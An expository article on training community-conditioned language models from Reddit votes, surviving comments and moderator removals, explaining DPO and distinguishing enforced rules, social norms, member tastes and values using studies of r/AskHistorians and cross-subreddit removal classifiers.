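# Enforced rules and member tastes in language models conditioned on online communities

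## How a language model is trained on a community's reactions

A community-conditioned language model receives the name of an online community along with each question, and its developers want it to answer as that community would like. They train it on members' votes on comments, the comments that stayed up and, in some cases, the comments that moderators removed. Much of this work uses Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits. Each subreddit has its own members, moderators and rules, and similar questions appear in many of them.

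Suppose a developer trains such a model and has it answer questions for r/AskHistorians, a subreddit where the public asks questions of people who know history well. The model writes long answers and cites its sources. Its output would look the same whether members like such answers and upvote them, or moderators delete everything else and so leave few short answers from that forum in the training data.

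The moderators of r/AskHistorians delete many comments. For *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, Gilbert (2020) interviewed moderators and members of the community and obtained the full log of one very popular thread from April 2017, including removed comments. Users had left 723 comments, of which 39 remained. Few of the removed comments were rejected answers, though. When one moderator counted partway through, 534 of 594 comments were asking or complaining about earlier removals.

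The depth of the model's answer could come from an enforced rule on r/AskHistorians, while its references come from a custom among contributors. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes r/AskHistorians as a community that expects detailed answers with cited sources, unlike r/History, which takes similar questions without enforcing such rules. The rules that Gilbert reproduces are a little looser. They require in-depth and comprehensive answers, but sources only on request, and many contributors supply them unasked.

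### Posts, votes and moderators

A Reddit thread begins with a post, which may be a link or text such as a question, and other users comment beneath it. Registered users can vote each post or comment up or down once, and can change their vote later. The score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an online introduction to the site, gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8. Posts with high scores appear near the top of the page and sink as they age, so the newer of two posts with a score of 8 appears higher. Votes therefore record users' reactions and also affect how many people see an item and can react to it.

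Volunteer moderators run the subreddits, write the local rules and can remove comments or ban users. Paid Reddit employees, called admins, enforce a site-wide policy on matters such as harassment, threats of violence and spam. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, also describe reddiquette, an informal code written by users. They read 1,000 subreddits by hand and found that only 523 had written rules. Reddit's *Content Policy* describes a community's culture as shaped explicitly by the rules that moderators enforce and implicitly by members' votes and discussions.

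Much of the removal is automatic. Moderators can configure a bot called AutoModerator for their own subreddit, typically with lists of words, phrases or patterns, and it filters or removes whatever matches. Reddit stated in its transparency report for the first half of 2024 that automated tools such as AutoModerator carried out over 71% of moderators' removals. In those months, moderators removed 1.6% of everything users created on the site, including private messages and chats, and admins removed another 1.5%. The share removed from the thread in Gilbert's study was far higher.

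The bot cannot judge whether an answer is comprehensive, but a newer tool might be able to. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, an optional system in which a language model judges whether a post or comment goes against the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later that year. Where moderators choose automatic removal, a model trained on the results would partly learn another language model's reading of the rules.

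Any of several parties can remove a comment. In a report to the state of California on the last quarter of 2023, Reddit counted removals of content that users or its own systems had flagged as possible harassment, attributing each removal to whoever acted first. AutoModerator removed about 1.49 million items, human moderators 784,000, Reddit's own automation 624,000, and the original posters 341,000.

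Anyone building a dataset needs to separate removed comments from deleted ones. In this field, "removal" means that a moderator or a moderation bot took a comment down, and "deletion" means that its author did. Where a removed comment already had a reply, Reddit shows "[removed]" in its place, while "[deleted]" points to the author. Deletion can be more common than removal. In a sample of posts analysed in the research notebook *reddit deletions 3*, authors had deleted 52% and moderators had removed 10%, so attributing every gap in that sample to a moderator would be wrong most of the time. Reddit also shows an author as deleted when the person has only closed their account, which is not a judgement on the text.

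The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) reported that posts removed from subreddits remained in users' comment histories. A dataset's contents may therefore depend on which part of the site its creators collected from, and when.

### From comments to a trained model

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can imitate many kinds of writer and favours none in particular. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model questions paired with answers worth imitating and adjusts its weights to make each word of those answers more probable. For a question $x$ and an example answer $y$, the developer reduces $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. This step does not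 compare answers. If the examples are long, the model learns to write at length, regardless of why they are long.

Comparisons come in with preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to one question, with a label for the one that was preferred. To learn from such pairs, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden number, its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

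$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. If an in-depth answer has a reward of 2 and a one-line answer has a reward of 1, the in-depth answer should be chosen about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, on many labelled pairs until its rewards predict the recorded choices as well as they can.

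Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Pairs therefore show how far apart two answers to a question are, but not whether either is good enough to be allowed. A moderator decides whether an answer is allowed, but the formula doesn't include that decision unless somebody builds removals into the labels.

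In the older procedure, the developer first trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, a method of trial and feedback, to push the language model towards answers with high rewards. The objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the language model after supervised fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model is unreliable, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

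Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method of Rafailov and colleagues for reaching the same objective without a separate reward model. They begin from a known result. The language model that best balances reward against the penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Solving for the reward gives

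$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, and let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of its probability for an answer to the reference model's. The loss is then

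$$L = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the formula gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning. Each training step then raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others, and it does so most strongly for the pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the procedure resembles ordinary supervised learning, with the reference model held fixed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related observation that the limit on drift is now implicit: the loss has no penalty term, and the ratios to the reference model do that work.

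With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 1 (the 73% case) means that the best model multiplies the reference model's odds of the in-depth answer over the short one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only about 2.7. Small changes to each word's probability can produce the larger factor, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If both answers are 200 words long, it is enough to raise the probability of each word in one by about 2.5% and lower the probability of each word in the other by the same amount.

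The finished model reflects both the reference model and the reward, because the reference model's probability for each answer is multiplied by a term that depends on the answer's reward. Kinds of answers that the reference model almost never writes will stay rare unless their reward is very high, while those it writes all the time can be common even if preferences don't favor them. The model in the r/AskHistorians case could therefore already have been writing long replies after supervised fine-tuning, before training used any votes.

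This training needs only a small change to make it specific to a community. Kumar and colleagues, for example, put the subreddit's name before the question in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The model then learns the probability of an answer given both the question and the name, so the same two answers can have opposite labels in two subreddits. Without the name, those labels would conflict, and if they were evenly split, the model would learn to give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. The name comes without the subreddit's rules or the reasons for members' votes, so the model has to learn what the name implies from the training examples and from anything the base model had already learned about that forum.

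### Votes, surviving text and removals

A developer can draw training examples from votes, surviving comments, or removals. Votes can be turned into preference pairs by taking two comments from the same thread and labeling the higher-scoring one as preferred. Comments that stayed visible long enough to enter a dataset can be used directly for supervised fine-tuning, with or without their scores. A developer who has the removed comments can pair each with one that stayed, or train a scoring model to tell the two groups apart. Reddit hides the text of removed comments from the thread, and Gilbert had it only because the moderators shared their log. When nobody has that text, removals affect the training data only by leaving those comments out.

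These records can conflict, as an example from r/AskHistorians shows. One of the subreddit's recognised experts told Gilbert that when he reached a question three or four hours late, somebody who had once read a chapter on the subject in a college class would already have posted what the expert considered a C-minus answer, and it would have 30 or 40 upvotes. Perhaps 8 or 10 people would see his own, better answer. A developer who built a pair from the scores would label the weak answer as preferred. If a moderator had removed that answer before anyone collected the data, there would be no pair, and the expert's reply would be the only example left to imitate. If the developer used the removal itself as a label, the expert's answer would be preferred. What the model learned from the thread could therefore depend on which record the developer used and how quickly a moderator acted.

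The moderators gave Gilbert similar reasons for not relying on votes. They said that most voters lack the expertise to judge an answer, that votes reflect the voters' biases, and that early comments get more votes regardless of quality. Some readers disagree. One wrote that he would rather see all the answers and let the community's votes decide.

Even if members' votes agree with the moderators' decisions, the votes may not reflect members' own tastes. The moderators of r/AskHistorians use the sidebar to ask members to upvote informative, well-sourced answers, so a member who upvotes one may like it or may be following the instruction. Members may also approve of a rule that conflicts with how they vote. In a census the moderators ran, 91.6% of respondents thought the moderation was about right. The census presumably missed people who had left because the moderation was too strict, but the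 result still suggests that the moderators are not simply imposing the rules on everyone else.

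## What counts as a rule, a norm, a taste or a value

If a history subreddit's sidebar forbids jokes, the ban is a written rule. If the moderators delete jokes, it is also an enforced norm. If hardly anyone there jokes, that is a descriptive norm, and if people generally disapprove of those who do, that is an injunctive norm. Member taste concerns whether members would enjoy the jokes if nothing forbade them, and member value concerns whether they would want a forum without jokes after thinking it over. Almost any of these can hold without the others, and a model that never jokes in that subreddit could have learned this from several of them.

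### Written rules and enforced norms

A written rule is text that a subreddit publishes about what people may post. An enforced norm is a standard that moderators or their bots uphold by removing comments that break it, whether or not it is written down. A written rule that moderators never act on is not an enforced norm. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) treated the recurring themes in moderators' removals as a subreddit's norms and found that most of them matched no written rule. Some subreddits, for example, removed comments that only said thank you.

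Chandrasekharan and colleagues present their findings as evidence of "what Reddit values". Removals can't establish that, because a removal shows what a moderator enforced, and members may not share the standard. They also say that some of the norms they identified are problematic, including those against thanking people and criticising moderators.

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) uses "social norm" only for informal rules. She says people enforce these, if at all, through gossip, open criticism or ostracism, whereas formal sanctions back codified rules such as laws. An unwritten norm that moderators enforce by deletion falls somewhere between the two. Bicchieri also notes that one group can impose norms on another, whose members then comply mostly because they fear punishment or hope for a reward. Moderators can impose norms on ordinary members in this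 way, although moderators usually come from the community themselves.

### What people do and what they approve of

A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people think others should or should not do. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued for distinguishing the two, which researchers easily confuse because people usually do what they approve of.

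Their first experiment used litter to separate the two kinds of norm. They watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital parking garage, where each found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The researchers had littered the floor at some times and cleaned it at others. This changed the descriptive norm but not the injunctive one, because people disapprove of littering in either case. When the floor was littered, 41% of people dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean.

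When an accomplice walked past and dropped a handbill first, 54% of people littered on the littered floor and 6% on the clean one. When the accomplice only walked by, the gap was narrower, at 32% and 14%. Cialdini and colleagues think the dropped handbill made people notice the state of the floor. If people were simply imitating the accomplice, littering should have risen on the clean floor, but it seems to have fallen. However, the drop from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant by itself, and neither was a similar drop in their second experiment.

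The visible comments in a subreddit show members what others do there, but moderators keep removing some of them. In a heavily moderated thread, such as the one Gilbert studied, the descriptive norm therefore depends on whether one counts all submitted comments or only those that stayed up. A model trained on the surviving comments can learn only about the latter.

Bicchieri explains why people follow a norm by what they believe about one another. *The Rules We Live By* would count the rule that answers should be careful as a social norm in a group if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it only on the condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, which she calls a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others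 might punish or reward them.

Bicchieri uses game theory to show how a norm changes people's preferences. Suppose two members each choose between a careful answer (C) and a quick one (D), and let each pair of letters give one's own choice first. A member who cares only about saving time would rank the outcomes

$$DC > CC > DD > CD$$

because it is best to dash off an answer in a forum that somebody else keeps good. This is the prisoner's dilemma: D is the better choice whatever the other person does. A member who follows the norm, and whose expectations hold, ranks them differently:

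$$CC > DD > DC > CD$$

When people do best by doing what others do, the same member may write carefully in one subreddit and carelessly in another, depending on what they expect of the people there. A record of careful answers shows what members chose given those expectations, not what they would choose without them.

Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than Cialdini and colleagues do. In her sense, people follow such a norm on condition that others do, as with a fashion. Brushing one's teeth is common but is not a norm of this kind, because Bicchieri would go on brushing hers if everyone else stopped. The broader sense is more practical for Reddit data, since a dataset contains what people wrote but not whether they would have written it if others had not. Contributors who supply sources unasked on r/AskHistorians might do so out of professional habit, because others do, or because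 they think readers expect it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them or see what they did when the others stopped.

### Tastes and values

Member taste is what members would rate higher if no rule or sanction affected their choice. Member value is a standard that members endorse on reflection, and it may conflict with their tastes. A taste need not involve a standard, since a reader can find an answer dull without thinking its author did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a similar distinction that Brennan and colleagues drew in 2013 between norms and shared desires. In their account, norms differ from shared desires because people can hold one another accountable under them.

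Values and injunctive norms are harder to tell apart, because both concern what people ought to do. The encyclopedia distinguishes a personal normative belief, which is what someone thinks people ought to do, from a normative expectation, which is what someone thinks *others* believe people ought to do. Member values are personal normative beliefs. Injunctive norms influence people through their normative expectations, which can be wrong.

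People's behaviour may follow what they think their group believes more closely than what they believe themselves. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, reports that many studies in social psychology find no correlation between people's own normative beliefs and their behaviour. Researchers more regularly find a correlation between behaviour and the beliefs people attribute to their group. If that also holds on Reddit, what members post may be a poor guide to their values, even when they are all sincere.

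In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) defines a person's private preference as the position he or she would take in a secret ballot. Secrecy removes social pressure, but it does not separate tastes from values, because a member could rate a joke highly and, on the same ballot, vote to ban jokes. A researcher has to ask both which comments members like to read and which ones they think the subreddit should allow.

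### Comments that separate a rule from a taste

Moderators and members often agree about a comment, and such a comment cannot show which group a model has learned from. The table gives one type of comment for each combination of whether moderators remove it and whether members like it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found both personal attacks and personal anecdotes among the themes of removed comments, although only some subreddits removed anecdotes. The columns are assumptions, because a removal does not show whether members liked the comment.

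| | Members like it | Members dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderators remove it** | An entertaining personal anecdote | A personal attack |
| **Moderators leave it up** | A detailed answer with sources | A dull answer that breaks no rule |

A scoring model could learn to give high scores to whatever moderators leave up (a rule-learner) or to whatever members like (a taste-learner). Both would score the detailed answer high and the personal attack low. Their scores would differ on the anecdote and the dull answer, because what moderators leave up conflicts with what members like in those cases.

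The same holds for preference pairs. Let a model's reward for a comment be

$$r = a\,e + b\,l$$

where $e$ is 1 if moderators leave the comment up and 0 if they remove it, and $l$ is 1 if members like it and 0 if they don't. A pure rule-learner has $b = 0$, and a pure taste-learner has $a = 0$. Between the detailed answer and the personal attack, the difference in reward is $a + b$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the detailed answer a 95% chance of winning, and with $a = 0$ and $b = 3$ it gives exactly the same. No number of such pairs would reveal which model was which.

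The difference between the dull answer and the anecdote is $a - b$. The rule-learner gives the dull answer a 95% chance, the taste-learner gives it 5%, and a model that weighs the two factors equally gives it 50%. Members like both the detailed answer and the anecdote, so that pair differs only by $a$, and the taste-learner gives each comment a 50% chance. A pair of comments from different cells can distinguish the models only if it includes an anecdote or a dull answer.

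This matters for methods that learn from the content a community has not removed. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) warns against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent, but its method assumes that responses a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to match its preferences. This assumption is reasonable for detailed answers and personal attacks. It is wrong about members' tastes when they enjoy anecdotes that moderators delete, though it could still be right about what members value.

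### Hard cases

Votes don't always show what members like. A member may enjoy an anecdote and still downvote it because the subreddit bans anecdotes. Since the rule influenced the vote, the vote is not evidence of taste. It could reflect a value, if the member agrees with the ban, or just a willingness to help the moderators. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, makes the same point about someone who joins a riot against the government. He would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government and may only think it dangerous to stay out of the riot. To interpret the downvote, it would help to know whether the member would still cast it if the moderators lifted the ban.

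If members have lived under a ban for years, lifting it might not immediately show whether they dislike what it prohibited. Suppose moderators banned jokes, and members resented the ban at first but have since come to find jokes irritating. They would now rate jokes low with or without the rule, so this is their taste, even though the rule produced it. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri accepts that the norms people internalise partly shape their attitudes, but she doubts that people internalise most social norms so deeply. Her 2014 chapter describes many of them as default rules, which people follow automatically until doing so becomes too burdensome. Members who had followed the ban in this way might keep downvoting jokes for some weeks after it ended and then stop. A researcher who looked only at the first week would mistake the habit for a taste.

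Members of a group can also systematically misjudge their peers' attitudes and feelings, which *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) calls pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, most members of a subreddit could dislike a rule while each assumes that the others support it. They would then perceive a strong injunctive norm with no shared value behind it. Moderators may help such a mistake persist, since Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that comments criticizing moderators are among those removed across most of Reddit.

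In pluralistic ignorance, people are mistaken about what others want. They may also misreport what they want themselves, which Kuran calls preference falsification. In Kuran's 1989 model, a person whose private preference is $x$ chooses the public position $y$ that maximises

$$V(y) = R(y) + N(1 - |x - y|)$$

$R$ is the benefit to the person's reputation. $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest, and it grows as $y$ gets closer to $x$. To apply this to the ban on jokes, let 0 stand for keeping the ban and 1 for lifting it, and take a member with $x = 0.8$, who mostly wants it lifted. Defending the ban is worth $R(0) + N(0.2)$ to this member, and opposing it is worth $R(1) + N(0.8)$. The member will therefore defend the ban in public whenever

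$$R(0) - R(1) > N(0.8) - N(0.2)$$

that is, when the gain in reputation exceeds the cost in honesty. Kuran assumes that the reputational benefit of a position rises with the share of people who already hold it publicly. A small change in apparent opinion can then bring many people over, and in his view this is why revolutions come as a surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. A subreddit's rule could likewise appear to have everyone's support until a few members objected. Reddit does not normally show who cast a vote, so this kind of pressure should distort comments more than votes.

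An enforced norm may never have been broken, so the definition has to cover what moderators would remove as well as what they have removed. Bicchieri points out that when a behaviour never occurs, an observer cannot tell whether a prohibition is the reason without knowing what people believe and expect. People may never have posted a knitting pattern in a history subreddit, either because they know moderators would delete it or because it never occurred to them. The comments and removal log would look the same in both cases. A researcher could check AutoModerator's settings for a matching entry, ask the moderators, or post a knitting pattern and see what happens.

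The prisoner's dilemma shows why a member can enjoy jokes and also want them banned without being inconsistent. One joke is fun to read, but several hundred would bury the answers. Bicchieri argues that norms exist because what people would like to do is often at odds with what is good for the group. For this member the ban is an endorsed rule, because moderators enforce it and the member holds the same standard as a value.

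A model that avoids jokes may have learned that moderators delete them, that members do not enjoy them, or that members want a forum without them. The choice between "rule" and "taste" leaves out the third possibility. The table of enforcement and liking also cannot distinguish a rule that members endorse from one that they merely tolerate. To tell these apart, researchers have to find standards on which moderators and members disagree, which requires asking members what they endorse.

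One comment can be evidence for several explanations. Suppose a joke gets 40 upvotes and a few scolding replies before a moderator removes it. The upvotes suggest that members enjoy jokes, the replies suggest that some members disapprove of posting jokes, and the removal suggests that the moderators enforce a ban. If some of the people who scolded the author also upvoted the joke, the ban is probably an endorsed rule for them. A detailed answer that stays up and scores well is less informative, because an imposed rule, a taste or an endorsed rule would explain it equally well.

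## What moderators' removals show

Removed comments should be a better guide to what a subreddit enforces than comments that stay up, but researchers first have to recover the removed text. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues saved comments as people posted them from May 2016 to March 2017, then requested each one again from Reddit 24 hours later. If Reddit returned "[removed]" in place of the text, the researchers looked up the original in their log.

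They found 4.6 million removed comments this way. They discarded about 100,000 written by AutoModerator and just over a million replies to other removed comments, because moderators often take down everything beneath a comment they remove. They also left out subreddits with fewer than 5,000 removed comments and those where most comments were not in English. That left 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits, ranging from 5,616 in r/jailbreak to 184,168 in r/The_Donald. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) released the comments in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* and noted that they did not know why moderators had removed any of them. The norms in the study are therefore the researchers' interpretations of the text.

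### Predicting what other subreddits would remove

Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained 100 classifiers, one for each subreddit. Each classifier learned from that subreddit's removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up, and it received only the text. The classifiers' mean F1 score was 71.4%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged comments that moderators had in fact removed, with recall $R$, the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged:

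$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If F1 is calculated for the removed comments, as is usual, a classifier that flagged every comment in such balanced data would have 50% precision and 100% recall, and so an F1 of 66.7%. The trained classifiers did only a little better.

A classifier's flags would be wrong much more often in a real forum, where removals are rare, than on balanced data, where half the comments were removed. Suppose a classifier has a precision and recall of 71.4% on balanced data, which means it wrongly flags 28.6% of the comments that moderators leave up. If moderators remove 5% of all comments, only about 12% of the comments it flags will be ones they removed.

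Newer classifiers do better on the same removals. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, separately for each of 97 of these subreddits and reached a mean F1 of 0.81. A single BERT model trained on pooled comments, without the subreddits' names, reached 0.73, so some of what makes removals predictable is specific to individual subreddits. But the removed comments came from ten months and the surviving comments from October and November 2016, so a classifier could have gained some accuracy from the events mentioned in the comments.

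The 2018 study used its classifiers mainly to predict whether a subreddit's moderators would remove a comment if someone posted it there. The researchers ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers, including comments from basketball and video game forums through the r/science classifier. This produced about 283 million predictions. In nearly all cases, nobody had posted the comment in the classifier's subreddit, so its moderators had never decided whether to remove it.

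The researchers then grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to flag the same comments. They obtained six clusters of between 3 and 43 subreddits, and four subreddits that each stood alone. This let them look for norms at three scales:

- **Macro norms** came from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove.
- **Meso norms** came from comments that the classifiers in one cluster flagged much more often than those outside it.
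- **Micro norms** came from comments that only one of the four isolated subreddits' classifiers would remove.

A topic-modelling program sorted each set of comments into ten topics by vocabulary. Three annotators read ten comments from each topic and independently described the norm those comments seemed to break, then resolved their disagreements. They identified 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms. The 2019 data release lists the same eight macro norms but gives the threshold as 85 classifiers, so it is unclear how close to unanimous the classifiers had to be.

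### Thanks, jokes and anecdotes

Most macro norms concern abuse that members probably dislike too, such as personal attacks, misogynistic slurs and racist or homophobic hate speech. The meso and micro norms help more in separating rules from tastes because they also cover remarks that people make in ordinary friendly conversation.

Comments that only express thanks are one example. The classifiers for two clusters, with 21 subreddits between them, tended to flag these comments, as did those for r/AskReddit and r/askscience. Another cluster had a norm against merely acknowledging that somebody had made a good point. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that such comments matter to the two people talking but are noise to everyone else following the discussion. That would be a reason for a rule against them even if every member liked being thanked.

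Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has a similar norm as a matter of policy. Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020), in *Norm violation in online communities*, report that users commonly post thanks and apologies, which moderators usually remove to keep the site free of clutter. They found that 14% of the comments posted on 2 December 2019 under questions about Java and Python had disappeared within two months, although users had deleted some of their own. Since users go on thanking each other, the removals reflect the site's policy on clutter more than what users like to write.

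Jokes and sarcasm violated a meso norm in a cluster of 22 subreddits, many of them known for heavy moderation, including r/AskHistorians, r/science and r/NeutralPolitics. The same cluster had norms against personal reactions and small talk. The researchers at one point describe the jokes as "(failed) attempts", so it is unclear whether moderators removed all jokes or only bad ones. If moderators spared the good jokes, their decisions might be close to members' tastes.

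r/history was in this cluster as well, despite its looser rules about answers. None of the norms reported for the cluster concerns depth or sources. The method looks for what a cluster's removals have in common, so it could easily miss a requirement that one member of the cluster enforces. Short answers may also have been a small part of what r/AskHistorians removed, as they were in the thread that Gilbert studied.

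Moderators treated personal anecdotes as violations in a cluster of mostly gaming subreddits, in a smaller cluster that included the horror-story forum r/nosleep, and in r/askscience, which had a written rule against them. In r/AskReddit, moderators removed comments that referred to historical events or cited Wikipedia, though no written rule prohibited either. A developer who gave a model only the published rules would leave out unwritten norms like these.

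Moderators may remove some comments because of where they appear. Kim and colleagues used a classifier that can score short phrases as well as whole comments, and in r/fantasyfootball it associated "should I use" and "thinking about starting" with removal. Members write such phrases when they ask for advice about their own fantasy teams, and the subreddit bans separate threads for these questions. The researchers could not check which thread each comment came from. If the ban explains the pattern, members enjoy these questions enough to keep asking them, and moderators object only to where they are posted.

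### Criticism of moderators and arguments about Trump

Abusing or criticising moderators was a macro norm violation. Moderators have a personal interest in removing these comments, so the removals are weak evidence of what other members want. Chandrasekharan and colleagues say that most of the comments came from members who were unhappy with moderators' actions, such as removing certain posts. In their example, the commenter predicts that the comment will be deleted and swears at the moderators of r/news. Moderators could have removed that comment to punish either dissent or abuse.

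The classifiers may have exaggerated this norm by reacting to the word "mod" itself. Kim and colleagues had two chatbots write 50 comments that used the word without criticising anyone. Of 60 subreddit classifiers, 16 predicted that moderators would remove all 50 comments. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the real comments containing "mod". The researchers take this as a sign that many communities have little tolerance for any discussion of moderators.

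That 90% comes from balanced data, in which moderators had removed half of the comments, and it would be much lower in the forum. If $q$ is the share of comments that moderators normally remove, the odds of removal in the forum are the odds in the balanced data multiplied by $q/(1-q)$. Kim and colleagues put $q$ at about 5%, which lowers the 90% to about 32%. If $q$ is instead the 1.6% that Reddit reported for all content in early 2024, the figure is about 13%. Moderators in these subreddits would still remove such comments several times as often as other comments, but most would stay up.

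Such removals also make up a small part of the total. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that the average community in its sample removed 102 posts or comments that did not mention moderators for every one that did. Even moderators who are quick to remove complaints about themselves may therefore spend nearly all their effort on other things.

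The macro norm about Donald Trump is harder to interpret. Chandrasekharan and colleagues describe it as a norm against opposing political views about him, with the forbidden side depending on the subreddit. If r/The_Donald removes criticism of Trump and r/hillaryclinton removes support for him, moderators in each are probably enforcing something their members want. But the cross-community predictions cannot show this pattern. A comment qualified only if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers flagged it, and the 100 subreddits included forums on both sides, so the comments that qualified probably did not do so because of the side they took. The study's example is a crude insult to Trump supporters, and the classifiers may have been responding to the insult.

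Some subreddits had other reasons for removing comments about Trump. The researchers know of some that banned the subject to avoid attracting his supporters from elsewhere on Reddit. They also think moderators removed such comments to stop polarised arguments taking over threads, and not necessarily because anyone found the opinions abhorrent. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the word "Trump" on its own got a removal score of 1.00 in r/Games and 0.93 in r/history, but only 0.58 in r/politics, where it was on topic. A member of r/Games might share the moderators' politics and enjoy political arguments, but still want the subject kept out of that forum.

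### From removals to values

The best argument for reading these norms as "what Reddit values" is that moderators are usually regulars in the communities they moderate. When moderators of nearly a hundred forums, on subjects from anime to personal finance, seem to reject the same behaviour, they may well be acting on a value most members share. This is plausible for personal attacks and racist abuse. But moderators also all work under Reddit's site-wide policies, and Reddit can ban a subreddit that keeps breaking them. Some of the agreement could come from that shared pressure, and the removals do not show how much.

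The study also treats removals by bots and by people alike, because the researchers could not tell them apart. Later work suggests that the distinction matters. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) used five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, ending in November 2022. Bots made 44% of the 4.3 million approvals and removals in those logs. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs and were mainly political or controversial, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

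About one action in seven was part of a dispute, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made conflicting decisions about the same item. In 87% of the disputes a bot acted first and a person last, and in 93% of those a person had directly approved what the bot removed. One filter for a banned topic searched for "tren" and caught a comment containing the word "entrenched". The 2018 study recorded each comment's status after 24 hours, so it counted a mistakenly removed comment as having stayed up if a person had restored it by then, and otherwise as evidence of a norm.

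Alipour and colleagues also found that almost 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators had put the whole thread under review. Other removals depended on the author, such as when an account was too new. Chandrasekharan and colleagues excluded replies to removed comments, but this would not exclude every comment that moderators removed with an entire thread. The dataset could therefore include a polite comment that was removed because of what somebody else had written.

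A comment's text and the subreddit's rules are often not enough to infer whether moderators approved or removed the comment. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a subreddit's name, description and rules, along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 across approvals and removals of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The model scored about 0.51 on disputes between human moderators and no better on undisputed cases involving bots. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still lack anything the moderators knew from outside the text.

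The annotators in the 2018 study also could not tell what norm was involved in 32 of the 100 topics they read, and they dropped those topics from the results. They were outsiders to most of the subreddits and saw the comments without the surrounding conversation. The 44 published norms are the ones outsiders could recognise, so the list probably favours familiar offences such as insults over standards that only regulars would understand.

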